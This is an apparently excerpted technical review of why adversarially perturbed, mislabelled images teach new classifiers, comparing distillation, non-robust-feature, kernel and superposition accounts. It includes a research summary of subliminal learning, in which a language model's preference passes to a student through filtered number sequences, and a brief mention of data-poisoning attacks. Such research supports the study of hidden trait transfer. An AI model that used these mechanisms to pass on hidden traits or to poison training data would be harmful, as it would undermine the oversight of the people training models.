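The averaging rule from the earlier linear example gives colour a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. On ordinary images, colour always outweighs shape, so the new classifier gives the teacher's answer every time. It therefore also scores 80%, although it was trained only on wrong labels.

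If colour matched the class only half the time, the student would still copy the teacher perfectly, and both would score 50%. Copying explains why the student agrees with the teacher, but the student's accuracy on real images depends on whether the copied feature is useful.

### How much of a network its answers reveal

Engstrom and colleagues also considered a stronger version of the distillation argument, that any model can be reconstructed from enough of its predictions. They accept this for linear classifiers. If the input has d numbers, about d + 1 points labelled consistently with the classifier are enough to recover it. Deep networks can fit arbitrary labels on more points than their training sets contain, so many different networks match the source model on every training image but differ from it elsewhere. They also cite a failed attempt by Milli and colleagues to reconstruct a ResNet-18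 from its predictions on random noise.

This argument shows that recovery isn't guaranteed, but it is weak evidence that recovery won't happen in practice. The digit classifier passed on most of its ability through pictures of clothes, which the counting argument gives no reason to expect. Gradient descent is more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others, and the likelier ones seem to be those that other networks also learn.

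Their better evidence is Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations. New classifiers learn almost nothing from images perturbed this way but do learn from ordinary PGD images, and the distillation account, as stated, can't explain the difference.

Distillation would explain Nakkiran's result if we added the condition that the teacher's behaviour must appear in the images as patterns that a new network readily learns. But patterns that separately trained networks readily learn, and that help classify real images, are very close to what Ilyas and colleagues call useful features.

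### Where the two accounts differ

The two accounts differ less than they first appear to. Wallace wrote that training on such a dataset lets a new model "somewhat recover the features of the original model", which Engstrom and colleagues would accept. Neither account predicts that the teacher's parameters carry over to the student, and both predict that a better teacher will usually produce a better student.

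They also agree that a student should share some of its teacher's mistakes, since two models that rely on green backgrounds will both misjudge a horse on grass. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports this kind of agreement for ordinary distillation. It measures how often a ResNet-18 student gave the same answer as its VGG19 teacher, right or wrong, on kinds of image that neither had trained on. For images reduced to edges, agreement rose from 12% to at least 30% with some distillation methods. Shared mistakes would be good evidence that something specific to the teacher had passed to the student, but they would not settle whether to call it distillation or feature learning.

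The accounts make different predictions when the teacher has learned something that isn't true of the data in general, as in the two-dimensional example. If distillation is the explanation, the student should partly reproduce the teacher's memorised answers, whereas the features account gives no reason to expect the student to succeed. On CIFAR-10, the new classifiers did well on test images that the teacher had never seen, so they must also have learned useful patterns from the teacher. If they had learned only memorised boundaries, they would have done well on the teacher's training images but no better than chance on new ones.

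Wallace's main demonstration changes how to read the 2019 experiment, because it shows that good accuracy after training on wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of non-robust features. Wallace's experiment does not separate robust from non-robust patterns. The useful information in its 18,768 unaltered photographs lies in which images received which wrong label, and it may well concern things people can see, such as a green background or a cat with a dog-like face.

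The evidence for non-robust features comes instead from the original design, in which the choice of label could not indicate which images were ambiguous to the source model, so information about the target class could come only from the perturbations. The perturbations were therefore needed to show that changes this small can carry that information, although Wallace is right that a model can learn from errors without them.

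### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

More recent work on language models has found a kind of distillation that often does depend on the weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiments. A teacher model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out everything except the numbers and train a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

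Cloud and colleagues also ran a small version of the experiment on MNIST, which Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs, but the extra outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. A student with the same starting parameters as the teacher then learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never sees a digit or a digit label, yet its digit outputs averaged 55.28% accuracy on real digits, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

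The explanation is that the student and teacher start from the same initial parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved that, from this shared start, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot point away from the direction in which the teacher moved. Kitkana and Arora found that over a full training run the student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition on about 78% of steps. When they removed that component from each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.14%. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and measured 75.16% accuracy with a shared start and 9.52%, or chance, without one.

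Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Through Noise* that only the student's output layers need to match the teacher's. The student still learned with new random hidden layers, or with a different architecture, as long as there were enough extra outputs. With a new random layer for the digit outputs, accuracy stayed at chance. Training the student doesn't update that layer, so it can map hidden activations to the correct digits only if it starts out like the teacher's.

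Results for language models are less clear-cut. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences also pass between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though often much more weakly. Among Pythia students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed.

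The image experiments don't need the two models to share an initialisation, because the labels train the new classifier's outputs directly. An image labelled "cat" trains the network's "cat" output, whatever the initial parameters. Wallace's new ResNet-18 and the classifiers of Ilyas and colleagues all started from fresh random weights, so the alignment that drives the MNIST version of subliminal learning can't explain their results. Researchers who fine-tuned a copy of the source model, or started both models from the same pretrained network, would have to rule that explanation out.

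## Mathematical accounts of why perturbations carry class information

The classifiers in the 2019 experiment could only have learned about the real classes from the perturbed images and their labels. Several mathematical models show how this could happen. In each, the perturbation follows the gradient of a trained model, and that gradient depends on the training data.

### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case simple enough to solve. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, which describes how widely inputs of one class spread in each direction. The best classifier picks the class under which x is more likely. When we subtract one log-likelihood from the other, most terms cancel and leave 2xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so the classifier is

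prediction = sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

The factor Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance, so a direction in which the class means barely differ can still get a large weight if the inputs vary even less along it.

Suppose two coordinates have μ = (1, 0.2) and standard deviations 0.5 and 0.1. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so either coordinate alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, and using both coordinates gives 99.8%.

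Suppose an attacker can move each input by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. For inputs with y = 1, the best attack moves directly opposite to the weight vector (4, 20), which has length 20.4. Before the attack, the score for these inputs has mean 8 and standard deviation 2.83. The attack lowers the mean by 0.5 × 20.4 = 10.2, to −2.2, and accuracy falls to 21.9%. The perturbation changes the second coordinate by 0.49, almost five standard deviations, and the first by only 0.10.

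A step of 0.5 has the same L2 size in every direction, but it covers one standard deviation along the first coordinate and five along the second. Ilyas and colleagues describe vulnerability as a mismatch between these two ways of measuring distance. The second is called the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). They prove a formula for an attacker who pays a penalty of strength C for larger perturbations. In that formula, a direction with variance s adds

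(Cs / (Cs − 1))² − 1

to the loss. With C = 200, the first coordinate adds 0.04 and the second adds 3. If the same total variance were split evenly, the sum would drop from 3.04 to 0.16, and an even split is always the best case for a fixed total.

The mean μ does not appear in this formula because the loss measures how well the fitted distributions describe the inputs. A low-variance direction therefore contributes even if the two class means coincide along it. The formula measures sensitivity, and only the weight Σ⁻¹μ connects that sensitivity to information about the class.

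Ilyas and colleagues also solved a slightly relaxed version of adversarial training for small ε. The learned mean stays correct, but the learned covariance becomes

Σᵣ = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix. A stronger attacker makes 1/λ larger, and Σᵣ then treats all directions more alike. The table applies this to the example with 1/λ = 0.1.

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy at L2 0.5 |
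|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Σ⁻¹μ | (4, 20) | 99.8% | 21.9% |
| Robust, Σᵣ⁻¹μ | (2.34, 1.46) | 98.7% | 85.6% |
| Difference of means, μ | (1, 0.2) | 98.1% | 85.5% |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 97.7% | 84.1% |

The robust classifier is about one point less accurate without an attack and more than 60 points more accurate under attack. Its gradient is also closer to the direction from one class mean to the other, at an angle of 21 degrees instead of 67. This fits the observation that gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people. Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy, since Ilyas and colleagues give a similar dataset on which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training on that dataset still finds a fragile classifier.

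The same example reproduces learning from shifted targets. After the attack, inputs of class y are centred at y(0.90, −0.29) and carry the label −y. Relative to the new label, the mean is (−0.90, 0.29), and the spread hasn't changed. The best classifier for this dataset has weights −0.90/0.25 = −3.6 and 0.29/0.01 = 29. On clean inputs with y = 1, the classifier's average score is −3.6 + 29 × 0.2 = 2.2, and it is right 74% of the time.

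The 2.2 is the attacked score with its sign reversed, and this holds in general. Writing w for Σ⁻¹μ, the new classifier's average score on clean inputs is

ε‖w‖ − wᵀμ,

which is positive only when the attack pushes the old classifier below chance. The earlier example with 201 coordinates had the same threshold. Here it holds with noise in the data and with the best possible weights.

Photographs don't follow two normal distributions, and image classifiers aren't linear. In this model, every input pushed towards a given class receives the same perturbation, whereas Park and colleagues found that a new network learns much less from shared perturbations than from individual ones. The classifier is also fitted to the true distribution, so it has no bugs, and the model can't produce perturbations like Nakkiran's, which don't transfer.

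### Perturbations as sums of training images

A real network learns from a finite set of images instead of a known distribution. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof for that setting. Their assumptions are:

- There are two classes, and the network has one hidden layer, fixed output weights and no bias terms.
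- The activation function is a leaky ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by γ, a number between 0 and 1.
- Training uses an exponential or logistic loss and continues indefinitely in infinitely small steps.
- The training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another.

Under these conditions, an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that the trained network makes the same decisions as the linear function

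F(z) = Σₙ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩.

Here ⟨xₙ, z⟩ is the inner product of a training image and the new input, and every λₙ is positive. The gradient of F is Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ, so an attack of size ε towards label t adds

η = ε t · Σₖ λₖ yₖ xₖ / ‖Σₖ λₖ yₖ xₖ‖.

The perturbation is a scaled-down sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. The images don't cancel because they are nearly at right angles to each other.

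Suppose a new network trains on the perturbed images xₙ + ηₙ with labels tₙ. Frei's theorem applies again, with new positive weights λ′ₙ. Substituting the formula for η gives a factor tₙ × tₙ, which is always 1, and the new decision function is

G(z) = Σₙ λ′ₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + ε (Σₙ λ′ₙ) · F(z) / ‖Σₖ λₖ yₖ xₖ‖.

The first term comes from the photographs and their assigned labels. The second comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as the original classifier, whatever labels the images received, because a perturbation towards +1 with the label +1 contributes the same amount to this term as one towards −1 with the label −1.

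With random labels, the photographs' contributions mostly cancel. Suppose the N training images are at right angles to one another, each has squared length d (the number of pixel values), and all weights are equal. Suppose also that a test input of the same length is slightly and equally similar to every training image of its own class, and equally opposed to every image of the other class. After division by Σλ′ₙ, the photograph term is about d/N and the perturbation term is ε√d. At ε = √(d/N), the perturbation term is √N times as large as the photograph term, or 100 times as large for 10,000 images.

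Kumano and colleagues prove that the two classifiers agree with at least 99.99% probability as N and d grow, except on inputs that closely resemble a few training images and barely resemble the rest. The proof also assumes that the positive and negative contributions to F(z) don't largely cancel.

Shifted targets are harder to analyse because, with two classes, every tₙ equals −yₙ and the photographs' contributions no longer cancel. In the example, their term becomes −d/√N, and the perturbations outweigh it only if ε is larger than √(d/N). But the proof works only if the perturbed images stay nearly orthogonal, which limits ε to about that same order. The agreement theorem therefore covers random targets but not shifted ones. To treat the shifted case, Kumano and colleagues also assume that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features, which is close to what the shifted-target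 experiment was meant to show.

The theorem is stronger when the perturbations are added to images of random noise, which contain no visible object for the perturbation to outweigh and no background objects that could leak information about the class. With enough dimensions and enough noise images, a network trained on these images agrees with the original network on almost any input. In an artificial test with 10,000 dimensions, accuracy on the original data rose from 54% with 10 perturbed noise images to 65% with 100 and 99% with 10,000.

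Kumano and colleagues then tested deeper networks, which the proofs do not cover, on ten-class image datasets. Their random targets excluded the true class, and the sparse attack changed only a few pixels.

| Dataset | L2, random targets | L2, shifted targets | Sparse, random targets | Sparse, shifted targets | L2 on noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 28.4% | 0.7% | 27.9% |
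| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 1.3% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 54.9% | 16.8% | 10.2% |

The theory predicts that random targets are easier than shifted ones, and they are in every row. It matches the results less well for noise images, where the agreement theorem is strongest but the CIFAR-10 classifier scored at chance. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may differ too much from photographs for a network to carry over what it learned.

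CIFAR-10 badly violates the right-angle assumption. Any two of its classes have 10,000 training images between them, so the theorem requires the cosine of the angle between any two images to be below 1/30,000. But among any 10,000 vectors in 3,072 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.015, about 450 times the limit.

The artificial dataset also had random labels, so it contained no real classes. The second network recovered labels that the first had memorised, much as in Wallace's experiment with 32 random points. The theorem establishes that the two classifiers agree, whether or not the first has learned anything that holds for new data. It therefore supports both the distillation account and the features account. Kumano and colleagues say they do not consider whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust.

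### Very wide networks

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the right-angle assumption and required a very wide hidden layer instead. In a wide enough network, each hidden unit's weights hardly move during training (known as lazy training), so the set of units active for a given image stays almost the same.

The derivation is short if the network is infinitely wide, has no biases and minimises the loss −y f(x). Let f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(⟨vᵢ, z⟩), where vᵢ are the weights of hidden unit i, αᵢ is its fixed output weight and φ is the activation function.

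1. Training for time T adds (T/N) αᵢ Σₖ yₖ φ′(⟨vᵢ, xₖ⟩) xₖ to the weights of unit i. Each training image contributes itself, with its label as the sign, if the unit responds to it.
2. The gradient of the output with respect to image xₙ is Σᵢ αᵢ φ′(⟨vᵢ, xₙ⟩) vᵢ.
3. Substituting the trained weights into this gradient gives a remainder from the random starting weights plus

(T/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ.

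For an ordinary ReLU, Φ(xₙ, xₖ) is the probability that a randomly initialised unit is active for both images. It is 1/2 when the images point in the same direction and 1/4 when they are at right angles. The perturbation is again a signed sum of the training images, but those similar to the attacked image now have larger weights. Each image therefore gets its own perturbation, which is closer to what PGD produces on real networks than the single direction in the first paper.

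Two networks trained on similar data should produce similar sums, whatever their starting weights, so perturbations should transfer from one to the other. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) had already shown that linear classifiers and certain two-layer ReLU networks can share adversarial perturbations when trained on similar data.

The remainder comes from one network's random starting weights and doesn't grow during training, while the main sum grows in proportion to T√d. Early in training, the perturbation therefore mostly reflects those weights. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can sort one-step perturbations by their labels even when they come from a two-layer network with random weights. A new model could fit such perturbations perfectly without learning anything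 about the original task, so only accuracy on clean images can show that they contain class information.

For perturbations used as training inputs on their own, with random labels, the theorem compares two functions:

f̂(z) = (1/N) Σₙ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z) ⟨xₙ, z⟩

ĝ(z) = (1/N²) Σₙ Φ(rₙ, z) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) ⟨xₖ, z⟩

Here rₙ is the perturbation computed for image n. With high probability, the original and new networks give z the same label if three conditions hold, up to logarithmic factors:

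- The size of f̂(z) exceeds a bound of order 1 + 1/T₁, where T₁ is the first network's training time.
- The size of ĝ(z) exceeds a bound of order 1/T₁ + (√d/ε)(1/T₂ + 1/√N), where T₂ is the second network's training time.
- The two functions have the same sign.

The first two conditions exclude inputs close to either decision boundary. The third usually holds when z consistently resembles one class more than the other. If ε grows in proportion to √d, adding dimensions always helps, because ĝ(z) grows with d and the bound does not. Larger perturbations, longer training and more images help only until another term dominates. When the perturbations are added to photographs, the second bound gains a term that grows with d/√N, so the new network needs more images.

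Kumano and colleagues tested the predictions on Gaussian data, on the digits 1 and 2, and on T-shirts and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. On the Gaussian data, agreement improved with the number of dimensions and became stable once the network had about 100 hidden units. The theorem requires a width of order d²(T₁ + T₂)², and d² alone is over nine million for CIFAR-10.

In both papers, the perturbation is a weighted sum of raw training images, but a deep network can also respond to textures and shapes that no such sum captures. The theorems explain how a perturbation comes to carry information about the training set, but not why such a small one fools an accurate classifier. In the Gaussian model, that vulnerability came from dividing by the variance. The classifier based on the difference between the two class means kept 85.5% accuracy under attack there, and the weighted sum is close to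 that difference if its weights are roughly equal.

### Robust and non-robust parts of a kernel

Kernel regression includes a similar division. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, does so by comparing how the network's output for each input responds to changes in the parameters:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), with gradients taken over the parameters.

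In an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps, this kernel, Θ, never changes. With a squared loss, the average prediction for an input x after training is Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y, where X is the set of training inputs and Y their labels.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split this prediction into separate features. They broke the matrix Θ(X, X) into its eigenvectors vᵢ, which are patterns across the training set, and its eigenvalues λᵢ, which give the strength of each pattern. Each pattern yields one feature,

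fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀ Y,

and the features add up to the full prediction.

The Gaussian example shows the effect of dividing by λᵢ. With many training points and the plain inner product as the kernel, there are two features:

| Direction | Eigenvalue per training point | Weight | Accuracy alone | Accuracy at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.16) | 1.28 | 0.79 | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| (−0.16, 0.99) | 0.018 | 2.12 | 61.5% | 0.01% |

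The second feature is useful and non-robust. It is a much weaker predictor than the first, but its small eigenvalue gives it the larger weight. Adding the two features gives a classifier proportional to (4, 20), the same fragile classifier as before. The same regression on the shifted-target data gives weights proportional to (−3.6, 29). This is the classifier that was right on 74% of clean inputs, so kernel regression reproduces that result too.

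Tsilivis and Kempe found the same pattern in the kernels of several network designs, using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images of cars and airplanes. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were recognisable, such as the image's main colour or its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the class but failed under attack and looked random to people. The leading features were similar across designs, which is another reason to expect perturbations to transfer.

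Gradient descent fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first. In the example, the first feature's eigenvalue is about 73 times the second's, so the second takes about 73 times as long to fit. Tsilivis and Kempe use this difference in speed to explain why networks gain accuracy and lose robustness as training continues.

Attacks can also be computed from the kernel alone, without access to a trained network's weights. On wide two-layer networks, these attacks worked about as well as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and eventually drove accuracy to zero. These perturbations can't depend on the weights a particular network learned, so for such networks the architecture and the training data are enough to produce fragility.

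In the two-dimensional example, dropping the second feature leaves a classifier that is both accurate and robust. When Tsilivis and Kempe tried the same approach on images, keeping only the robust features of a standard kernel, they could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. This is consistent with the trouble others had building a dataset from robust features alone.

Adversarial training seems to succeed by changing the features. In a deep convolutional network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed quickly in the first few epochs and then settled, and its 20 largest eigenvalues became more dominant than after standard training. The fixed-kernel theory can't describe these changes, and it doesn't describe standard training of practical networks well either, because their kernels also change. Like the Gaussian model, the theory leaves out bugs specific to one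 network, because the average prediction of an infinitely wide network has no random quirks.

### Superposition and interference

Interpretability researchers have proposed superposition as a different source of fragility. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Stevinson and colleagues studied this interference. It stays small for ordinary images because they activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many.

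Suppose a layer of 20 dimensions represents 100 features, with directions of length 1 spread as evenly as possible. The typical cosine between two directions is then about 0.2. If the attacker can change the features by a total L2 amount of 0.5, the best attack on one target feature raises it by 0.22 and changes each of the other 99 by about 0.045, up or down. The network's readout of the target rises by 1.12, compared with 0.5 for an attack of the same size without superposition. Four fifths of the 1.12 comes from unrelated features.

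Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature appears less often. Across 30 networks, adversarial vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per dimension, but it dropped temporarily where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

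Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of networks compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one. However, adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

The evidence from a realistic network is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features from a long list, on ResNet-18 models of different robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust models' activity better, which suggests less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But nobody can yet control superposition in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it makes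 the network robust. Better reconstruction could also have another cause. If adversarial training concentrates a network on a few dominant patterns, as Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel measurements suggest, its activity may be easier to summarise regardless of superposition.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected this account to non-robust features. Using the same kind of small network, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 inputs by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarially trained networks kept only the 30 robust inputs at all four sparsity levels tested. Standard networks kept all 100 inputs at two of those levels.

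The match is perfect, but the set-up makes that likely. The attack size, 10% of the average input length, was roughly 0.9 or more, while a "non-robust" input could never exceed 0.2. Reconstructing such small values gains little and exposes the network to much larger errors. The task also has no class labels, so "non-robust" here means faint, and the experiment doesn't test whether a faint pattern predicts a class.

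### Would interference teach a new network?

In one line of a table, Gorton and Lewis explain learning from mislabelled images by saying that attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". Neither they nor Elimadi trained a new network on mislabelled adversarial inputs.

In the 100-feature example, the answer depends on how a second network arranges its features. If it arranges them independently of the first network, the side effects mostly cancel, and the same perturbation changes its target by about 0.22 ± 0.09 instead of 1.12. The remaining change comes mainly from raising the target feature directly, which adds a small amount of real evidence for the class, consistent with the features account.

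Such a network would struggle with shifted targets. In its training images, the visible object strongly predicts the assigned label, and dozens of slight changes to unrelated features also predict it. Only the faint direct evidence for that label would help it classify clean photographs. If interference were the only cause, we would therefore expect something like Nakkiran's result, in which the perturbations fool the first network but the second learns almost nothing useful from them.

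The prediction changes if both networks arrange their features in the same way. If the directions are evenly spread, the side effects and the direct evidence combine into an exact multiple of the target's direction. The second network can't distinguish the perturbation from real evidence for the class, so what it learns also works on clean images. Correlations in the data can make separate networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, as they did in the experiments by Stevinson and colleagues.

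The superposition account can accommodate the shifted-target result only by also assuming that the networks share arrangements. This assumption is stronger here than in transfer experiments, where both networks train on ordinary data. In the 2019 experiment, the new classifier has to develop its arrangement while training on perturbed images with wrong labels. The artificial classification task used by Stevinson and colleagues would allow a direct test. The experimenter knows the true evidence for every class in that task, and so could remove the direct evidence from mislabelled attacked inputs and train new networks on them.

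## Do non-robust features help models that learn without labels?

The classifiers in the 2019 experiments all used supervised learning, which means they trained on labelled images. Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features also help networks trained without labels. These networks gained much less from the features than supervised networks did, and the team concluded that the features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

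### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on images alone, using a task whose answers come from the images themselves. The resulting network, called an encoder, turns an image into a representation. Li and colleagues compared supervised training with three self-supervised methods.

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours at random. Training makes the encoder's representations of the two copies similar and those of different images dissimilar, so the encoder learns features that the alterations preserve. Li and colleagues used a version called SimCLR.

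Masked image modelling hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in from the rest. To do this well, the network has to learn how the parts of objects and scenes fit together.

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to its training images. It can then generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Its internal activations also carry information about an image, so researchers can use them as a representation.

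These encoders don't output classes, so researchers use a linear probe to test what they have learned. They freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its representations, with labels. The probe can only compute weighted sums of the values in each representation, so its accuracy shows how well the encoder already separates the classes.

### Usefulness across training methods

Li and colleagues define the usefulness of a kind of feature for a given training method. It is the probe accuracy of an encoder that trained with that method on images containing only that kind of feature. Some methods do worse than others even on ordinary images, so the team divides by the accuracy on those:

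relative usefulness = accuracy from one kind of feature / accuracy from raw images

Cross-paradigm usefulness is the lowest of these ratios across the four training methods, which the team calls paradigms. A feature that works perfectly for three methods but fails for the fourth therefore has low cross-paradigm usefulness.

The team used supervised models to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table compares how useful the versions are.

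| Dataset and features | Masked | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Lowest, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.134 |

The reported minimums for Tiny-ImageNet don't match the other columns, where the lowest ratios are 0.691 and 0.074. Using these values instead slightly widens the gap between robust and non-robust features.

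On CIFAR-10, supervised training kept more of its accuracy with non-robust features than with robust ones. The other three methods kept between 30% and 50% of theirs. On Tiny-ImageNet they kept less than 15%, while supervised training kept 64.5%.

An encoder with a low ratio can still have learned something. In a separate test, the team's contrastive classifier had 78.51% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. If that figure also applies here, a ratio of 0.433 means about 34% accuracy, more than three times chance. Robust feature leakage could account for some of this accuracy, since Goh reached 23.5% with leaked linear features on a similar dataset. For masked modelling, the ratio of 0.307 means accuracy was at most 30.7%, so leakage could explain most of it.

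### What is left when the labels are gone

The non-robust dataset isolates non-robust features only when its images are paired with their labels. A truck labelled "cat" still has visible wheels, and a self-supervised encoder, which trains without labels, can learn about wheels from it as it would from an ordinary photograph. Li and colleagues then trained the probe on the same altered images, where only the faint patterns match the labels. If the encoder has discarded those patterns, the probe has no features that match the labels.

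The earlier example with two Gaussian classes, where either coordinate alone predicts the class equally well, shows how large this effect can be. In a non-robust version of this data, the first coordinate comes from a random starting input and only the second matches the label. A supervised classifier trained on that version uses the second coordinate and scores 97.7% on clean data. A classifier that uses both coordinates together scores 99.8%, so the relative usefulness is 0.98.

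Suppose a linear autoencoder trains on the same data. It compresses each input to one number and reconstructs the input from it, so it does best by keeping the direction that varies most. That is the first coordinate, which has a variance of 1.25, compared with 0.05 for the second. A probe trained on these representations can do no better than guess, and the relative usefulness drops to about 0.51, even though the second coordinate is exactly as informative as it was for the supervised classifier.

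The result also depends on which data the probe is trained on. If it were trained on the original data, the same encoder would give 97.7% accuracy and a ratio close to 1, because the first coordinate does predict the class there. Li and colleagues' formula uses a probe trained on the original data, but in their experiments they trained it on the altered dataset. This is a better test of whether the encoder kept the faint patterns, but it doesn't measure quite the quantity they defined.

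Work on data poisoning, in which someone alters training images to spoil the resulting model, fits this explanation. Perturbed CIFAR-10 images can ruin supervised training even when they keep their original labels, as with the ResNet-18 described earlier, which scored 6.25%. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) trained encoders on such images using three contrastive methods, and the encoders still learned representations that separated the classes well. They attribute this to the perturbations clustering by class label, which contrastive training doesn't use.

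Faint patterns are also at a disadvantage when a model learns by reconstructing images. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained a classifier on Tiny-ImageNet photographs reduced to the directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and it reached 45% test accuracy. A classifier trained on only the lowest-variance directions, which explain 20% of the variance, reached 55%. Autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first, so they learned the more informative ones late in training.

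A perturbation is even fainter. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so a typical image is at an L2 distance of about 14 from the average image. A perturbation of size 0.5 makes up about (0.5/14)², or 0.13%, of that distance squared. A network could ignore the perturbation and reconstruct the image almost as well.

Masking somewhat changes which patterns are worth learning. In the linear models of *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), ordinary reconstruction rewards total variance, while masked prediction rewards only correlations between different pixels. A faint pattern can therefore be worth learning if its visible part helps predict its hidden part, but not if it looks like independent noise.

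These theories don't explain every result in the table. Balestriero and LeCun prove that masking can help an encoder learn features for recognition, whereas adding Gaussian noise does not. Yet on CIFAR-10, non-robust features kept more of their usefulness with the diffusion model, which trains with Gaussian noise, than with the masked model.

### Non-robust features from self-supervised models

The features in the main experiment came from supervised models, so a fairer comparison also takes features from the other methods. Li and colleagues perturbed starting images so that a contrastive, masked or diffusion model would respond as if they contained information about a different target image. They then trained all four kinds of model on the perturbed images. The table shows accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images, where chance is 10%.

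| Source of the features | Starting image | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Noise | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Contrastive | Photograph | 22.18% | 41.80% | 14.33% | 11.91% |
| Masked | Noise | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Masked | Photograph | 14.11% | 9.29% | 32.80% | 21.78% |
| Diffusion | Noise | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |
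| Diffusion | Photograph | 12.47% | 9.86% | 18.25% | 39.41% |

In every row, the features worked best for the method that produced them, which suggests that each method has non-robust features of its own. A contrastive encoder reached 60.02% using patterns hidden in noise, so supervised training is not the only kind that can learn from non-robust features, and "shortcuts tied to supervised training" is too narrow a description of them.

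The same table also limits the objection about missing labels. Supervised training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, yet it reached only about 20% on the contrastive features. A probe on a contrastive encoder did two to three times as well with the same images and labels. So the methods must differ in which patterns they learn easily as well as which their training rewards. This is the best evidence for Li and colleagues' view, although they trained the supervised networks for 50 epochs and the contrastive ones for 2,000, and did not tune the settings.

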